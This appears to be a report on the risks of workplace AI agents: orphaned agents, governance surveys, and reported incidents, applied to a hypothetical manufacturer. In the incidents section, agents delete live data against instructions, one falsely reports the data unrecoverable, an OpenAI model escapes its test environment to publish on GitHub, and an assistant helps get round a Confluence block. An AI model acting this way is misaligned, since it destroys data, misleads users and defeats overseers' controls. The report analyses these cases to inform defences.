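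Deepgram's design is safer, but it can interrupt work. If the engineer's departure cancelled the key for the stock figures, the warehouse would be without them the next morning. Deepgram therefore warns administrators before they remove someone with active keys, and recommends creating the keys for live systems under a service account. GC AI recommends organisation keys for scheduled jobs because such a key "survives staff changes". This keeps useful programs running, but it can also leave orphaned agents.

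The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity. That would give Tarnbrook clearer logs and let it set narrower permissions, but its agents would no longer stop running when their builders left. The advice still seems right, because a company that depends on an agent tied to one person's account will be tempted to keep that account open after the person leaves.

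### An estimate of how many agents lose their owners

A company can estimate how many agents it orphans each year by multiplying its staff, its yearly turnover, the number of agents per person, the share of agents with their own credentials, and the share of those that it misses when people leave. With illustrative figures for a company of 1,000:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 orphaned agents a year

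The 200 people who leave had built 100 agents. Of these, 40 have their own credentials, and the company overlooks 12 of those 40. Tarnbrook, with 2,000 staff, would overlook 24.

Only the turnover figure has much support. SailPoint's survey put UK turnover at 21 per cent in the past year. On credentials, Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* reports a survey in which 43 per cent of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31 per cent sometimes ran agents under a person's identity. These are shares of organisations, not of agents, so they can't replace the 0.4. The other two inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. It falls to 2.4 a year with 0.1 agents per person, and rises to 96 with two agents per person and 60 per cent missed.

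If the company never finds any of them, 12 new ones a year add up to 60 after five years and 120 after ten. If it finds and closes a quarter of the existing total each year, the number levels off at 48, because a quarter of 48 is 12, the number added each year.

Some orphaned agents will stop when a key expires or a system changes, but keys can last a long time. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites GitGuardian research that found 64 per cent of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026. Keys that haven't been exposed may last even longer, because their owners have less reason to cancel them.

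The estimate leaves out staff who change roles within the organisation, and it assumes that everyone who leaves the organisation leaves behind the average number of agents. In practice, one engineer might leave behind a dozen, while twenty clerks might leave behind none. The estimate also counts an agent that emails an unread weekly report the same as one that can change the order database.

### What the surveys measure

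Four surveys come closest to the problem. SailPoint, which sells identity software, asked about the logins of staff who leave. Okta, another identity software company, surveyed security chiefs about AI agents in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit, asked whether companies could trace what agents do, and later (2026) asked how companies retire them.

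| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint, 2026 | 333 UK IT decision-makers | SailPoint | 77% do not disable leavers' logins immediately |
| Okta, June 2026 | 306 security executives in six countries | Okta | 47% are confident they can identify all their agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | Strata Identity | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions across all environments |
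| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |

Every sponsor sells products for the problem it asked about, and Strata and Token also helped write the questions. Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers.

SailPoint's 77 per cent could include both a company that takes an hour to end a leaver's access and one that takes a month. The respondents came from large organisations, according to TechRadar's *UK businesses are putting themselves at risk due to poor cyber hygiene*, so the figure is weak evidence about small firms. In an undated US survey of 313 personnel, sales and help-desk staff, half said that ending a leaver's access took three days or longer, NetSec.news reports. In another survey, of 500 IT and security decision-makers, nearly all believed they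 could withdraw access within 24 hours, but more than a third admitted they had failed to do so, according to HRTech Edge.

Press coverage sometimes claims more than these surveys can support. National Technology News' *UK businesses face cyber risk from old user logins, study says* reports that late deactivation contributed to a 160 per cent rise in compromised logins. Horton gives the figures for late deactivation and compromised logins without saying that one caused the other, and a survey of company practice can't show where stolen logins came from. The subheading of TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* says that 48 per cent of former staff keep their credentials for months. But according to the article, 48 per cent of the technology leaders surveyed admitted that former staff still had access, which could mean only one person at each company.

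These figures also concern people's accounts. If Tarnbrook cut the delay from three days to three minutes, the engineer's script would still run.

Okta's survey found that 20 per cent of organisations leave the management of agents to whichever team deployed them, though it did not report a figure on leavers. Aembit reports that only 9 per cent of respondents to a survey it sponsored said their identity team was responsible for agents' access. The people who close a leaver's account may therefore have no list of the agents that person built.

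The share of companies that can name a person responsible for an agent's actions may be lower than 28 per cent, because sources describe that figure differently. The Cloud Security Alliance describes it as the share that can trace an agent's actions "to a human or system", while Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) describes it as the share that can trace them to a human sponsor. If Tarnbrook traced a deleted record to "the reporting server", it would meet the first description but still not know whom to contact.

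In the January survey, 82 per cent of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see what was running. Some of the unknown agents may still have had owners, so the figure does not measure how common agents without owners are. Sixty-five per cent had experienced an incident involving an agent, but the survey did not report how many of those agents had lost their owners.

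None of these surveys identifies a confirmed case of harm from an orphaned AI agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* has the nearest example, a breach at the internet company Cloudflare through machine credentials that should no longer have worked, but it concerns credentials in general rather than an AI agent whose owner had left. This lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a company that can't trace an agent's actions would struggle to tell that an orphaned agent had caused the harm.

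### Knowledge that leaves with people

An agent can be dangerous even with a current owner if that owner doesn't understand it. Suppose the warranty manager leaves and Tarnbrook moves his agent to a service account so that it keeps working. His successor can read its instructions, including one to accept claims from a certain distributor for 36 months instead of 24. She doesn't know that the extension was part of a settlement covering only one faulty batch of seals. She leaves the rule alone because it looks deliberate, and Tarnbrook pays for an extra year of repairs on every pump the distributor sells.

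The instructions also depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. The agent treats any order number beginning with 7 as an order for spare parts, which was correct when the manager built it. Tarnbrook then starts using 7 for a new range of pumps. The manager would have remembered the rule and changed it, but his successor has no reason to connect the new numbers with the warranty mailbox.

He also knew when not to trust the agent. It tended to misread emails about two pumps, so he looked through those himself on Friday afternoons. This check was not part of the software or anyone's job description, and it ended when he left. Tarnbrook's records would show that the agent had worked well for two years, but not that his checks were part of the reason.

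Assistants arguably reduce this kind of loss. Before the agent existed, the manager kept the warranty rules in his head, and they would all have been lost if he had left. Now at least the 36-month rule is in writing. If the engineer spends her last month recording how the ordering system works, an assistant with retrieval can answer her successor's questions for years, including those the successor would be embarrassed to ask a colleague twice. If somebody added the rule about phoning suppliers to the payment procedure, every new clerk would see it.

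The manager's old chats might also explain the settlement. Removing someone from an organisation's Claude plan does not delete their data, and the organisation's export still includes it, according to Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*. However, searching a former employee's conversations raises privacy questions.

The argument depends on someone keeping the notes up to date. The engineer's notes will be accurate on the day she leaves but less so each month. The assistant may quote them just as fluently when they are wrong, so staff may not notice the errors, whereas they would at least know that the engineer had left. Staff also tend to write down what they do but not why, and they can't record habits they aren't aware of.

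Tarnbrook could test how much of the engineer's knowledge an assistant preserves. In her last month, her colleagues could write down the questions they ask her. After she has finished her notes, they could ask the assistant the same questions while she is still there to mark the answers. They could repeat the test six months later with someone else marking.

### Owners, expiry dates and registers

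In 2025, OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of software security risks, published a ranked list of risks for non-human identities, the accounts and keys that programs use. "Improper offboarding" ranks first and, according to Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10*, includes identities left behind by departing staff. Keys that stay valid for too long rank seventh (*OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial translation). Experts from security companies, including Astrix, led the project (Skverer, 2025, *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*). Tarnbrook can use the list to decide what to check, but not to judge how often a problem occurs.

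A named owner gives people someone to ask. In Microsoft's identity system for agents, every agent identity must have a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether it is still needed. A technical owner is optional. Microsoft notes that the creator often serves as sponsor for an unpublished agent, so the accountable person is often the one whose departure causes the problem. Some kinds of group can also be sponsors, which keeps a sponsor in place when one member leaves. But each member may assume that another is paying attention, so two named people may work better.

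Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. The overview says that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, but the setup instructions describe the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for employees who change roles or leave. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that without such workflows the transfer still happens, but nobody receives a notice and the agent keeps its permissions.

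Simform, a consultancy, concludes that a leaver's agent is transferred only if an administrator has set this up and the leaver's record names a manager. In its example, a finance manager resigns a few months after her head of department. Her record names no manager, so her agent keeps running under her name after she has left. Tarnbrook could check this by giving a harmless agent to a test account and then closing the account.

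Even a successful transfer may put the wrong person in charge. The warranty manager's superior runs all of customer service and has never seen the agent. A handover before the manager leaves would be better, because the successor could check a week of the agent's decisions and ask the manager about any she can't explain.

An expiry date works even if nobody notices the departure. Microsoft lets organisations grant an agent its access in a package with an end date. The sponsor receives a warning and can request an extension, and if the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. In the estimate for 1,000 staff, suppose that every agent's access lasts a year and nobody renews an orphan's. People leave throughout the year, so an orphan would keep its access for about six months on average:

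12 × 0.5 = 6 orphaned agents at any time

That compares with 60 after five years without expiry or any other check. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* points out that access granted directly, outside a package, has no end date, so the benefit disappears if staff grant access that way. It also disappears if sponsors approve every renewal automatically, as users of coding agents do with most permission requests. Before extending an agent's access, Tarnbrook could ask the sponsor to describe something the agent did in the past month. An expiry can also stop an agent that people need, so the date should fall on a working day and the warning should go to more than one person.

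Rules that remove inactive agents help less with orphans. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a trial policy that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This policy would remove abandoned drafts but not the engineer's script, which runs every night and so would never count as inactive.

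A register lists an organisation's agents. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording who owns each agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it logs in. For Tarnbrook's purposes, the register should also record why each agent exists, the assumptions behind its instructions and which of its answers need checking. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of organisations in the Strata survey had a register that updated in real time, 32 per cent had a slower one and 8 per cent had none, while another 32 per cent planned to build one.

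A register can miss agents that are not added automatically. Simform reports that every new agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio has received an identity automatically since July 2026, but that Microsoft 365 Copilot's simpler Agent Builder does not use these identities. The engineer's script would appear in the register only if she had added it. Tarnbrook could look for gaps by listing every working key and service account each month and checking the names against its current staff. It would need to investigate keys without a current owner, and the first month's count would be a better starting point than the estimate.

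## What reported incidents show

Harm from orphaned agents is hard to confirm, but other failures are better documented. Since 2023, journalists, security companies and the organisations themselves have described cases in which an assistant gave wrong advice, deleted live systems or exposed passwords. In the most widely reported cases, the company involved and the press disagree about the cause.

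### Wrong advice that somebody followed

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer had an in-house agent analyse it. The answer was meant only for the engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without waiting for approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

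Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, confirmed the incident but told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question and that a note under the answer identified it as automated. Clayton added that the engineer who followed the advice could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. According to The Decoder, Meta also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

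The Information, which broke the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent caused the exposure "by taking action without approval". This is compatible with Meta's account. The agent's action was to post the answer, and an employee who followed the advice then changed who could open the data. Some later reports do not separate these two steps. The News International's *AI gone wrong?* says that the agent's response "resulted in an accidental disclosure", as if the answer itself had contained the data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the correct sequence but puts the exposure at over two hours.

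Nobody has published the question, the answer or the change that the employee made, so outsiders can't judge how easy the mistake was to spot. It is also unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer anyway. If so, an approval step would have helped only if the engineer had noticed the error. Meta would have had another chance to catch the error if it had required a second person to approve any change that opens user data to more staff, whoever wrote the advice.

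Amazon described a similar mistake in the same month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour period when customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

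Amazon does not say what the advice was or which incident it led to. Some coverage links the old wiki page to the six-hour outage, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company blamed that outage on a faulty code release. The incident involving the wiki page may have been much smaller.

The press and Amazon also disagree about how large a part AI played overall. An internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC also saw the original wording. Whoever deleted the reference may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistake, and we can't tell which from the two versions alone.

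Accounts of what Amazon did next also conflict. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says that Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. But in a note obtained by CNBC, a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon's denial and the note could both be true if the extra checks depend on which system an engineer is changing rather than on whether AI helped.

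Tarnbrook's finance clerk could make the same mistake with the 2019 payment procedure. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. Tarnbrook could also remove expired pages from the search index, which would protect the clerk even if he never checked a source's date.

### Destructive actions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings the system ran on, and service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* takes this account from the Financial Times, which relied on four unnamed people.

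Amazon says the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. The engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, which an AWS spokesperson described to The Stack as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. In its published reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its length or address whether Kiro deleted anything.

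According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. AWS has since made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

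The Financial Times also reported an outage involving another AWS tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon called the broader claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Without a description of what the tool did, this case adds little to the Kiro one.

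A better-known deletion in July 2025 affected Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. He was building an application by giving plain-English instructions to an agent from Replit, which provides online programming tools. Lemkin wrote on social media that he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, and that it then deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

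Lemkin was in a similar position to Tarnbrook's warranty manager, who builds software that he cannot check himself. If Lemkin had believed what the agent said about the backup, he might have lost the data permanently. An agent's account of its own accident comes from the same model that caused it, so Tarnbrook should write its recovery instructions in advance and keep them separate from the agent.

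AI experts can have such accidents too. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw to sort her email. It deleted messages without permission. Futurism reports that it nearly emptied her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She was experimenting on her own computer, so Meta's permissions for internal tools did not apply.

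### Disclosure

Samsung's 2023 leaks became the standard early warning about chat tools. The Korean press reported three leaks within about 20 days of the company's semiconductor division allowing staff to use ChatGPT. Two employees pasted in source code to get help with it, and another submitted a transcript of a recorded meeting to produce minutes. The text went to another company's servers, where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it. Samsung first limited prompt length and later banned generative AI tools on company devices. Each employee chose what to paste, so a filter on prompts might have stopped at least some of the text from leaving the company.

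A user of an agent may not see what data leaves the company. NordLayer, which sells network-security software, described a quality assurance engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's written instructions directed the assistant to a file containing an access token it needed. The file also held passwords for live systems and logins for a personnel system and a business-reporting service. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

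When the assistant later worked on a fresh copy of the project without that file, it collected all the settings stored in the computer's environment, which exposed more passwords. Its output then included a warning that it had "leaked secrets" and a recommendation to replace them. This useful warning, described in the headline as a confession, came only after weeks of exposure. NordLayer does not name the company or report that anyone misused the passwords.

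The engineer asked for an ordinary code review and could reasonably have assumed that the assistant would read only what it needed. A clearer request would probably not have helped, because the project's instructions pointed to the file. A secure password store that releases only the password each task requires would have prevented most of the exposure. At Tarnbrook, the engineer who maintains the ordering system could start by checking which files her coding agent has to open and what else is in them.

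Permissions also matter when an agent can both read internal material and publish. The security researcher Olejnik describes having to remove internal content that an organisation's agent had treated as ordinary information. He argues that an agent with access to several systems will combine what it finds in them, and may not distinguish internal material from material for publication unless its permissions separate the two.

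OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a disclosure by one of the company's own models. Staff were testing an unreleased model, designed to work alone for long periods, on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The challenge's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed those instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way out of the restricted test environment to do so.

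OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was small in this case, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a customer's data.

The conflict between the two instructions resembles indirect prompt injection, except that no attacker planted an instruction. The people who wrote the challenge's rules did not expect the model to treat those rules as permission to publish. Tarnbrook could face a milder version of this problem if its warranty agent follows an instruction on a distributor's form to "copy all correspondence to our claims address".

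OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can combine into something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed failures was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the monitor adds. The company restored limited access and says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

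### Restrictions avoided for convenience

In NordLayer's other case, an employee wanted an assistant to find something in Confluence, a system for storing company documentation. The company had connected the assistant to Confluence, but the connection appeared to block the relevant pages. The employee asked whether creating an API key would provide another way to reach them, and the assistant confirmed that it would.

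TechRadar's summary says the agent bypassed the restriction, but in TechRadar's own account the employee proposed the alternative. This matters for the remedy because a warning to staff might have stopped the employee, whereas a rule limiting the assistant to its approved connection would have worked without the employee's cooperation.

It also matters whether the employee knew that the block was deliberate. A blocked page looks much like one that fails to load because of a faulty connection, and people routinely look for another way when software doesn't work. Tarnbrook could show that the block is deliberate with a message such as "The personnel department has closed these pages to the assistant", followed by the name of someone to ask. NordLayer recommends giving staff approved routes to what they need, because people may circumvent a restriction that offers no alternative.

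The report identifies no harm beyond the access itself. The employee may have been entitled to read the pages, in which case the alternative route broke only a rule about what the assistant could read.

### Outside access

In March 2026, the security company CodeWall announced that its automated testing agent had gained access to data behind Lilli, an internal assistant at the management consultancy McKinsey. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo concludes that, as far as the public record shows, the agent used ordinary weaknesses in the web software around the assistant and did not have to trick the language model. D'Angelo co-founded a company that tests AI applications, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, although his conclusion plays down AI's role in the incident.

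McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. CodeWall published large figures for the material it could reach, but no proof that would let others check them. According to BeyondMachines, analysts question whether CodeWall retrieved these records or only counted what the database contained. If it only counted them, both companies could be telling the truth.

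The researcher, Price, told The Stack that he had followed McKinsey's policy on reporting vulnerabilities, which he regarded as permission to test. He said McKinsey's team had read and amended CodeWall's account before the two sides agreed a publication date. This review makes the account more credible on the main facts, but it also gave McKinsey a chance to influence what the public learned.

Employee requests played no part in this, and staff training would not have prevented it. An assistant used only by employees can still have parts that are exposed to the internet. Tarnbrook should test those parts as it would test its public website, and also plan for planted instructions like those used in EchoLeak.

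### Which cases involved ordinary users

About half the cases involved ordinary users.

| Case | Route to harm | Was an ordinary user involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, forum answer | Wrong advice | Yes, both the engineer who ran the agent and the employee who followed it |
| Amazon, old wiki page | Wrong advice | Yes |
| AWS, Kiro | Destructive action | Yes, with wider permissions than AWS expected |
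| Replit database | Destructive action | Not strictly: a founder trying out a supplier's product on his own data |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Destructive action | No: a private experiment |
| Samsung | Disclosure | Probably, though with an outside tool |
| NordLayer, passwords | Disclosure | Yes |
| OpenAI, GitHub | Disclosure | No: staff were testing an unreleased model |
| NordLayer, Confluence | Restriction avoided | Unclear: it depends on whether the employee knew the block was deliberate |
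| McKinsey | Outside access | No |

The clearest cases all involve engineers. This is weak evidence that skilled users can do more damage because their tools reach more important systems. Technology companies adopted agents early, employ many engineers and attract reporters, whereas the press is unlikely to report that a clerk at a pump manufacturer saw a colleague's salary.

None of these accounts includes how long the person had been in the job, so the cases don't establish whether new staff cause more accidents. Roytburg discusses the Amazon outages alongside the company's dismissal of about 30,000 corporate staff between October 2025 and January 2026. Nobody has published evidence that the people who used to update the wiki were among those dismissed, and internal wikis also go out of date at companies that haven't dismissed anyone.

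### What the public record leaves out

Most organisations never publish their accidents. The Meta case became public because The Information saw internal documents. AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but did not release it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. OpenAI published its own failures but chose which ones to describe. Futurism notes that Meta might want to play its incident down out of embarrassment or play it up to make its AI look powerful.

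How visible an accident is also affects which kinds people hear about. Suppose companies have 100 outages and 1,000 quiet disclosures in a year, and that one outage in ten reaches the press, compared with one disclosure in 500:

Outages: 100 × 1/10 = 10 published cases

Disclosures: 1,000 × 1/500 = 2 published cases

News coverage may overstate how common outages are relative to disclosures, because customers notice when a shop stops working but rarely learn that the wrong employee read a file. Suppose, for example, that disclosures were ten times as common as outages. A reader of the news might still think outages were five times as common as disclosures. Tarnbrook therefore should not set its priorities by counting published cases of each kind.

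Incident databases don't solve this problem because they are often based on press reports. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) has a machine-written summary, and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". The Verge, however, describes an in-house tool that only resembled OpenClaw. Severity labels also differ between companies. SEV1 is Meta's second-highest level, while Roytburg describes Sev 1 as Amazon's most severe.

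Surveys reach organisations that never appear in the news, but they usually count organisations rather than events. In a survey by SailPoint, cited by ITPro, 39 per cent of respondents reported that agents had accessed systems without authorisation. A company with one such event would give the same answer as one with hundreds. NordLayer's two cases have a different weakness, because the company found them with a product it sells and chose them from an unknown number of cases.

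The largest gap is the number of times nothing went wrong. Amazon said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how risky those changes were. The four incidents on the shopping site, one of which involved AI by Amazon's count, show how little can be learned without that. If AI tools were involved in half of all changes, one incident in four is fewer than expected. If they were involved in a tenth, it is more than expected, but even then the chance of at least one in four is

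1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent

assuming that the incidents were independent and AI made no difference to the risk. One week of outages could therefore neither support Amazon's claim nor refute it.

### Blaming the user, the access or the model

Meta and Amazon both put much of the blame on people, and there is a reasonable argument for this. The employee at Meta knew that the advice came from a machine, had the authority to make the change and could have tested it. Staff are still professionally responsible for what they do on a tool's advice, and they have less reason to check that advice if they are never held accountable for the result.

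Almost any accident could have been prevented if somebody had known better. Readers who see that an answer is labelled as automated know that it may be wrong, but not which part, and physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. Disciplining one employee would do little to stop the next person from following plausible but wrong advice. The term "user error" can also mislead. In the Kiro case, Amazon uses it for misconfigured access controls, but the engineer who used the role may not have configured it.

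Amazon's explanation is therefore partly an argument about access design. Amazon comes even closer to that argument in its account of the wiki case, where it concedes that its own systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. The main remedy AWS announced, compulsory peer review, changes the system. So does Replit's separation of test and live databases, which protects customers who are inattentive or don't know what a live database is.

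Hindsight makes this explanation look stronger than it is, though. After any accident, investigators can find a permission whose removal would have prevented it, but a company that removed all such permissions in advance would have agents that could do very little. Restrictions can also fail. OpenAI had told its model where to post and confined it to a test environment, but the model still reached GitHub.

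Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that Meta's agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a person who trusted it. He concludes that most organisations are planning for the wrong threat. He is right that limiting the agent's access to data would have made no difference, but the employee who followed its advice had powerful access, and Meta could have put a check on that access.

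The evidence that the model was at fault is strongest where an agent ignored an explicit instruction, as Replit's and OpenAI's agents did. Wharton's article argues more broadly that language models predict text without understanding consequences, so an organisation should expect confident advice that is wrong. According to Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer, agents forget rules between sessions and sometimes break rules they have just received, which is a limitation of current technology.

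Amazon replies that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The Verge also accepts that a person could have given the bad advice at Meta, but adds that a person might have tested it first. Humans could make the same mistake as the AI, but Amazon's reply doesn't show that they make it as often. In experiments on harmful success, agents often cause damage while completing a task, but the experiments did not test human engineers on the same tasks. In the wiki case, a person reading the outdated page might have drawn the same wrong conclusion, or might have noticed that it described a system Amazon no longer used. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which without seeing the page.

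These explanations compete for blame, but the causes work together. Suppose that 2 per cent of an assistant's answers to engineers are dangerously wrong, that engineers follow half of those, and that the surrounding systems let one mistake in five spread:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 2 serious incidents in 1,000 answers

Halving any of the three figures halves the total, so the calculation is no reason to call one of them the real cause. But some are harder to halve than others. Tarnbrook cannot retrain a supplier's model, and the evidence on training staff to be vigilant is discouraging. Tarnbrook can remove the coding agent's access to the live order database in an afternoon, although the engineer would then have to make some changes by hand.

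When Tarnbrook investigates an accident, it could therefore record every condition that had to be present, instead of choosing one cause from a list. If the warranty agent credits a customer twice, the report would note that the customer wrote twice, that the agent did not compare the claims, that the claims system accepted the duplicate, and that nobody reviewed the payment. The manager could reword the agent's instructions the same day. Someone else would have to change the claims system, and the report should name that person.
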